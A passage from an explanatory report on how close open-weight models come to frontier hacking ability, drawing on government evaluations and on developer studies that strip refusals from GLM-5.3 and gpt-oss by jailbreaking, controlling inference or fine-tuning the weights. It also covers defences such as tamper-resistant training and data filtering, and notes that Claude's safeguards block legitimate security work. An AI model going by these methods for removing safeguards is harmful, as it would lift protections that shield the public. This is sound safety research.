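It first gave them 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw, attacking a website or breaking a code. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months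 older.

AISI also ran both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

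AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore spans the results of two kinds of test. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shrunk, although the new range depends mostly on one model. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

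The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Low prices let an attacker try many times, but that doesn't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

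### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But it judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly behind even Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91%. Public tests can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is, because its developer may have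 trained on the questions and because the best models all score near the maximum.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and has to write the most powerful attack it can. Scores depend on how many of 16 milestones the attack reaches, the most serious being the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected defenders, scored 57%. So GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, but the best closed model was by then far ahead of them.

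### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a week the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It does not give an estimate in months of how far the model trails closed ones.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
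| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, so we know that the model can complete the attack but have little evidence of how often it would. The average for the leading US models in the first row comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article also suggests an explanation for Kimi K3's weakness. If Moonshot AI trained the model partly on Claude's answers, as an American official alleged, the training material would contain few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block them. This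 explanation is speculative, and the next leading open model did not have the same weakness.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that also tested the model's safeguards, reports CAISI's conclusion of 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested it on ExploitBench, but the first attempt went wrong, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. According to the logs, it had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks.

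The institute changed three settings in its harness. Two affected whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and the third explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, or 52%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 5.22 and GLM-5.2 at 3.37. It reached the most serious class of attack in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The institute doesn't know which of the three settings mattered most. It published these results four weeks after reporting, on 2 October, that advanced attack-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

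CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, but it took the best of three attempts at each task, whereas the Japanese institute allowed one. Both scores are close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August, so on this one benchmark an open model roughly caught up in under five months.

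### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for the same model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
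| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

CAISI's figures make open models look closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. The two organisations tested different models on different mixes of tasks. An open model tends to look closer to the frontier on short tasks and public tests than on long or unpublished ones. The lag is even longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

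The lag also depends on which dates are used. GLM-5.3 was announced on 14 August and its weights followed two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so the lag is half a month longer if measured to the release of the weights. Six to seven months before the announcement is January or February, before Mythos Preview. But in late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) restated the result in *The Epoch Brief* as a match with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from then gives March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The same figure could therefore mean that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview or that it has not, depending on the date from which one counts back.

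The tests also compare different groups of models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an earlier set of open models trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of three months. It has also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. That comparison goes back to 2023 and includes closed Chinese models, so it doesn't contradict the shorter lag for open models.

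In the joint test and in CAISI's own, the testers switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with the filters on, so none of these figures compares the models that attackers can actually use. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, so an attacker may already find it more useful than a stronger closed model that blocks the work. A comparison with the filtered versions would be more informative about marginal risk, and it could show a much shorter lag or none.

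### Chips and running costs

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both belong to a class of models with about 744 billion weights, according to SemiAnalysis. At 8 bits, each weight takes up one byte, so the file takes up 744 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and 744 / 80 = 9.3, so the weights alone fill ten chips. The same calculation for other open models gives:

| Model | Weights | 80 GB chips at 8 bits | 80 GB chips at 4 bits |
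|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 35 | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 10 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1, or a gaming card |

These are minimum figures, because the text a model is processing also takes up memory. Compression can reduce quality, but CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. CAISI used newer chips with more memory, such as Nvidia's H200. Eight H200s hold about 1,100 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single server.

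Few users need to own such a server. Many companies host open models and charge by the token, so a 100-million-token attack run can cost $46. The Japanese institute put the cost of its whole ExploitBench test of GLM-5.3 at $679, or about $17 per task. But the hosting company handles every request and can keep records or close an attacker's account. Renting chips and running the downloaded weights on them avoids this, and ten H100s cost about $1,000 a day. Attackers can also hijack cloud machines, and 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of open-weight models running on them.

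Smaller models lower the cost further. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If the same lag held for hacking, a gaming computer could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027. But the finding concerns general performance, and it is more than a year old.

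### Lambert's argument about computing power

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his AI newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that people were exaggerating the danger of an open model as capable as Mythos Preview. He concluded that such a model would give the best attackers better tools, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet." An attacker would need the weights, a harness with tools the model knows how to use, and enough computing power to run it. Lambert guessed that Mythos Preview had about 8 trillion weights and would need around 100 H100s, at roughly $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could afford that than could download the weights.

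He warned readers not to rely on his numbers, and his figure for computing power now looks much too high. GLM-5.3 scores close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with less than a tenth of the weights he guessed Mythos Preview had. At the rental price he used, running GLM-5.3 costs about $1,000 a day.

Lambert's point about tooling has held up better. The Japanese test is an unusually clear example, since the same weights scored 4% in one configuration of the harness and 52% in another. But the testers needed only the logs and three changed settings to fix this. Anyone who publishes a working configuration saves others that work, and public harnesses are a natural place to publish one. Tooling therefore delays attackers less than his argument requires.

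He was also right that the number of capable attackers matters more than the number of downloads. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each. That price would put off most teenagers, but a criminal group could easily pay it.

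In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited what he had written a few weeks earlier: that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold, that little public evidence of harm had followed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. After a surge of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expects an expensive period of adjustment rather than a collapse.

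### Defended targets, further tuning and the next jump

The benchmarks provide little evidence of how well models can attack well-defended targets. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. It was also built with a route for the attacker to find, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it and gives it initial access. ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, without the sandbox that separates it from the rest of the browser and the computer. The flaws it tests are also public, so a model's training data may include the solutions.

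The Firefox experiment was more realistic, because a user only had to visit a web page for an attacker to take files from their computer. Lambert notes that the attacker still has to set up the page and get victims to visit it. In another controlled test, by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

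Other limitations may make the open models look weaker than they are. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and neither it nor AISI fine-tuned a model for hacking, which anyone with the weights could do. GLM-5.3 suggests how much further training can help. SemiAnalysis describes it as the same class of model as GLM-5.2 with "a major agentic post-training pass", and it scored two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. Z.ai has far more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so an outsider would probably gain less, though nobody has measured how much less. The Japanese institute warns that a low score under one set of conditions does not prove that an open model lacks an ability.

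The lag may also change. AISI stressed that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench scores suggest that one open developer soon matched them, at least in writing attacks on known flaws. Closed models have since advanced again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November. That is eight points above Fable 5.1, a gain equal to the average gap between the best open and closed models in the first months of 2026. The duration of this new lead can't be measured until an open model reaches the same score.

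## Experiments on removing and hardening safeguards

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model only has to overcome its trained refusals. Two developers have measured how well such refusals withstand attacks, and other researchers have tried to build more durable protections.

### Why trained refusals are easy to undo

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training later teaches it when to decline, but that knowledge stays in the weights. Someone who wants to undo the refusals therefore only has to change whether the model answers, without teaching it anything about weapons or hacking.

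Nothing in further training preserves a model's habit of refusing unless some of the user's training examples reward refusals. Refusals can even weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to produce harmful output. They also note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Further training can therefore easily remove the developer's safeguards while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place.

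### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026. Vonk, a blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, goes through the results in detail in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

The first test was ExploitBench, with its 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference of six attempts. CAISI's much higher score for GLM-5.3 doesn't conflict with the 12% result, because it includes credit for partial attacks.

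In each of the second test's 100 tasks, the model had to take full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero, and Anthropic concludes that the newer models have crossed a threshold. An attacker who can try many programs doesn't need a high success rate.

An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions show that a successful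 attempt may need little skilled labour, but two sessions are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

GLM-5.3 does refuse when a user asks it outright to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways around this, 50 times each, in a simulated environment. The methods differ in how much access to the model they require:

| What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | The same method against Claude |
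|---|---|---|
| Only the ability to send the model text | 64% | Claude refused |
| Control over how the model runs | 92% | Anthropic's interface does not allow it |
| The weights | 100% | Impossible, because the weights are not public |

Anthropic's summary, that the attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models, is accurate, but both models faced the same attack only in the first row. Claude's protection was clearly better there, though this does not show that Claude resists every text-based attack. The other two rows measure the effect of releasing the weights. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, users could try those methods on Claude too, and there is little reason to expect its refusals to survive.

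Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3's weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered version refused 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Most attackers don't need to pay even that, because altered versions of the model were online within days of its release.

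Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. As Vonk points out, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to Claude, and the study ends with a request that governments test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk also objects that Anthropic describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and never mentions that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. He thinks both accounts can be true, because users could remove whatever refusals Z.ai added in that time.

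CAISI, which has no model to sell, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking, so the findings on capability don't depend on trusting Anthropic. Outsiders can check the findings on GLM-5.3's refusals by downloading the model and repeating the tests. They don't have access to Claude's weights or filters, so they depend more on Anthropic's account for the findings on Claude.

Claude's stronger safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic said it expected the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of its current top model, to block penetration testing, bug bounty work and exploit development. Security professionals do all three legitimately, but Anthropic did not yet have good enough controls to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and those whom Claude refuses are an obvious example.

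### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

OpenAI had run a more demanding experiment in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. Developers of open models usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this tests the wrong model, since a determined attacker will modify the weights first. They therefore tested the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could make.

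According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

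The imagined attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. That is a far stronger opponent than one with $4,400. Wallace and colleagues played this part with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, which lets a model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The experiment had four parts:

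1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its score on graduate-level science questions held up.
2. They trained a biology version on specialist questions and taught it to make better use of a web browser.
3. They trained a hacking version on 264 security puzzles, with access to a command line and a browser.
4. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. In biology they also compared them with the leading open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

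In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of its improvement came from losing its refusals and having a browser.

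The hacking version hardly improved, and the small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't use it 74% of the time, and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. In the simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program on his own machine, but on a live system the failures would probably expose him.

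OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology with open models, and that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

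The first conclusion rests on two comparisons, that the fine-tuned model was no better than o3 overall and that o3 was below High. The margin was thin in biology, because OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High the month before. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why a real attacker might do better, including their small training sets and simple harness. The second conclusion is better supported, because they fine-tuned only their own model and not its rivals, which would tend to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI was still judging a product it wanted to release, although it published the method, which lets others criticise that method.

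Anthropic and OpenAI each removed nearly all of a model's refusals with little or no loss of its other abilities. Without refusals, gpt-oss still could not finish a simulated network attack, while GLM-5.3 builds working browser exploits. OpenAI justified releasing its model by arguing that even the worst version was not dangerous enough to matter. The developer of a model like GLM-5.3 cannot make that argument about hacking, and would need either a different argument or a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

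### Training a model to resist tampering

One way to get such a safeguard is to attack the model repeatedly while training it. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, checks how well the attacked copy answers dangerous questions, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harm(A(θ))

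L_useful is the model's error on ordinary tasks, which should be small. A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, and L_harm is the attacked model's error on dangerous questions, which should be large. The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for protection.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for making safeguards harder to remove and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, though the protected models lost some general knowledge. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues) examined this method and a similar one. Small changes to the attack broke the protection, and in some cases repeating the same attack with a different random seed was enough.

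This may be because the formula rewards resistance to the attacks in A, while a real attacker can choose others. The dangerous knowledge may also still be in the weights, only harder to reach, so an attacker who finds a new way to reach it can recover much of it at once. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless include this research among the methods that future open releases will probably need.

### Leaving dangerous material out

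O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning, and therefore from revealing, dangerous information. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. Because the models were otherwise alike, any difference in their knowledge should come from the filter.

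The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted these attacks more than ten times as well as models with protections added after training.

It is worth working out how large that attack was. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total is

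6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need under nine hours, which costs less than $50. A model the size of GLM-5.3 would need much more computing, but the attacker's main problem would still be collecting suitable text equivalent to more than 2,000 books and knowing enough to choose it. With an unfiltered model he can skip this, because the developer has already collected the text. A state laboratory could probably assemble the material itself, so filtering helps most against novices, the group that most worries biosecurity experts in connection with AI.

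According to Casper and colleagues, the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biology. The two results are compatible because the same facts recur in many documents, so a model that sees half the usual material on a subject can still learn most of it. OpenAI also compared two models that differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues compared near-identical ones, so their result is better evidence of what thorough filtering can do. But they worked with small models, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models,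 which learn more from each example, need much stricter filters. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until an expensive training run has finished.

### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

Filtering requires someone to sort trillions of tokens correctly, and the result is permanent, so a developer who wants to offer vaccine researchers a model that understands viruses has to train a second one. Modular training tries to avoid both problems by reserving some of the weights for the dangerous subject. Training on text that the developer has marked as dangerous changes only those weights. The developer can then publish a copy of the model without them and keep the complete model for approved users.

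This can also make sorting errors less serious, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, they tend to absorb related unmarked text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a very small model, with 254 million weights, using Wikipedia's biology articles as a stand-in for dangerous material. When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the biology as after a standard method of making a finished model forget. However, the model learned everything else slightly less efficiently.

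Anthropic and the company AE Studio took up this approach in 2026 with modular training that confines dangerous knowledge to removable parts. It suits a closed developer especially well, because one training run can serve both the public and vetted customers. An open developer could use it too, but would have to delete the dangerous parts before publishing, and any knowledge that had leaked into the remaining weights would be published too. The developer would also have to guard the complete version, since a thief who copied it would get everything the public release left out.

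### Documents, tools, and why code is different

All three methods protect the weights, but an agent also works with text that its harness supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions using dangerous information they hadn't learned in training if it was supplied in their context, for example by a search tool. The browser's part in the biology results for gpt-oss also suggests that an agent can draw on more than its model has learned.

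This weakens filtering but doesn't make it useless. The information has to exist somewhere the agent can find it, and an attacker who already has the right document gains less from a model that only repeats it. The model may still help the attacker understand the document and work out why an experiment failed. A model with no background in the subject is likely to be worse at that, especially where the answer depends on practical experience that nobody has written down. No test described here measures how much worse, and an agent that can search for hours will probably make up part of the difference.

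Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology. Much of what makes a model dangerous in biology is specialised knowledge about particular organisms and procedures, which programmers and accountants don't need. Attacking software depends far more on skills that every good coding model needs, such as following a program's logic, noticing mistakes and testing guesses. Even if a developer removed every article about exploits, the model might still work out an attack from its general understanding of code. Removing enough data to prevent that would make the model bad at programming and unable to find flaws for defenders.

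OpenAI's failed attempt to make gpt-oss a better hacker fits this explanation, since the model mostly lacked general skill at long tasks. GLM-5.3 complicates it, because Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A developer could leave that practice out as a kind of filtering, and the large gap between GLM-5.3 and its predecessor suggests that doing so might matter a good deal. But a skilled outsider can also add the practice later. How much that helps probably depends on the starting model, and the general coding ability of open models keeps improving.

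## Controlled tests of open models running as agents

Every agent needs a harness, but how much the choice of harness matters is less obvious. Limiting harnesses would do little to limit autonomous agents if their ability comes mostly from the model, but public harness code adds to the danger if a good harness can make a weak model strong. Researchers test this by running the same model in several harnesses and several models in the same harness.

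### One model in several harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with many tools and long sets of standing instructions. The third, mini-SWE-agent, is an open harness that gives the model only a command line and has a core of about a hundred lines of code. The models had to repair real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection drawn from open-source programs. Because a model's output varies from run to run, Liu and Han also repeated many runs unchanged. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models completed, with commas separating repeated runs.

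| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

No harness was best for every model. Switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same harness again, while switching model changed the outcome of 26%. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, averaged over four models.

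Scores did differ noticeably for some combinations of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably in part because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a length limit cuts off an answer. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Costs varied more than scores. GLM-5.3 Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain.

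Small tests can easily mislead. Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Much of the spread in the 25-task test that Zaninotto cites could therefore be due to chance.

A larger experiment with stronger open models produced results consistent with Liu and Han's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, on 642 programming tasks in three open harnesses. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. Differences between models would have explained more if the test had included a weak model.

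The choice of harness made a much bigger difference in other comparisons. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. The harnesses that Liu and Han compared were all made for programming. This may explain most of the disagreement, if a harness poorly suited to the task lowers scores a lot but suitable ones perform about equally well.

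The effect may also be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on programming tasks. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored between 23% and 39% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73% and 78%. Different teams produced these scores, and the newer range mixes two models, so the trend is only rough. It also may not hold outside programming. *Mingbird* (2026) cites differences of up to 28 points for the same model on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that on command-line tasks, each of three open harnesses tended to fail in its own way with either of the two models tested. When OpenCode failed, it typically idled until time ran out.

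Small models seem to need the most help. The security firm SRLabs ran a Qwen model on a Mac laptop, and it reported about as many flaws in two applications as large cloud models did, "but only with the right scaffolding". The count doesn't show how many of those flaws are real. In an experiment on the blog of the internet registry APNIC (2026), a smaller Qwen model could not run the flaw-finding harness, and the researcher used GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's own chips instead. By contrast, PentesterLab (2026) describes a security company that is removing parts of its harness because current models can do the reasoning those parts handled.

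### Semgrep's test of GLM-5.2

In June 2026 the security company Semgrep reported that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude Code at finding a common flaw in web applications. The flaw lets a logged-in user open someone else's record by changing an identifier, such as an invoice number, because the program never checks who owns the record. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) scored each system with F1, which combines the share of reported flaws that were real with the share of real flaws the system found. GLM-5.2 scored 39%. The text gives 32% for Claude Code, but the results list 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer versions of Opus.

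| Model | General harness | Semgrep's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |

GLM-5.2 ran in a simple harness called Pydantic AI, while Opus ran in Claude Code, so both the model and the harness differed. Running Opus in Pydantic AI, or GLM-5.2 in Semgrep's harness, would have separated the two effects. It is also unclear which harness GPT-5.5 used outside Semgrep's own, which is listed as "Codex (Katie assumes, does not know)". The comparison among open models is more direct because they all ran in Pydantic AI with the same prompt. GLM-5.2 beat the next best of them, MiniMax M3, by 16 points.

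Semgrep's own harness added 25 points for Opus and 41 for GPT-5.5, far more than switching between general harnesses usually does. It lists the places where an application accepts requests and points the model at them, so part of the search is done before the model starts. Semgrep sells the harness and ran the test only once, on one dataset, but the result is plausible. It suggests that specialised harnesses should be considered separately from general ones.

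In a July follow-up, *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), Semgrep ran each model five times on its most difficult program, which had 27 known flaws. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each found about 14% of the flaws per run, but GLM-5.2's findings varied more between runs, so it found 22% over all five, compared with 15% for Opus. This inconsistency is a problem for a defender who wants full coverage, but it matters less to an attacker who needs one flaw and can repeat a cheap scan. The five models together missed 19 of the 27 flaws. Semgrep acknowledges that the harness again differed between models.

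Some press coverage claimed much more than the test showed. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, cited Semgrep's scores under a headline saying that GLM-5.2 had "matched Mythos on bug-finding", although Semgrep had not tested Mythos. Semgrep reported in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* that by August, GLM-5.3 detected flaws about as well as Opus 4.8 for a seventh of the cost, but still trailed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

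### Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3

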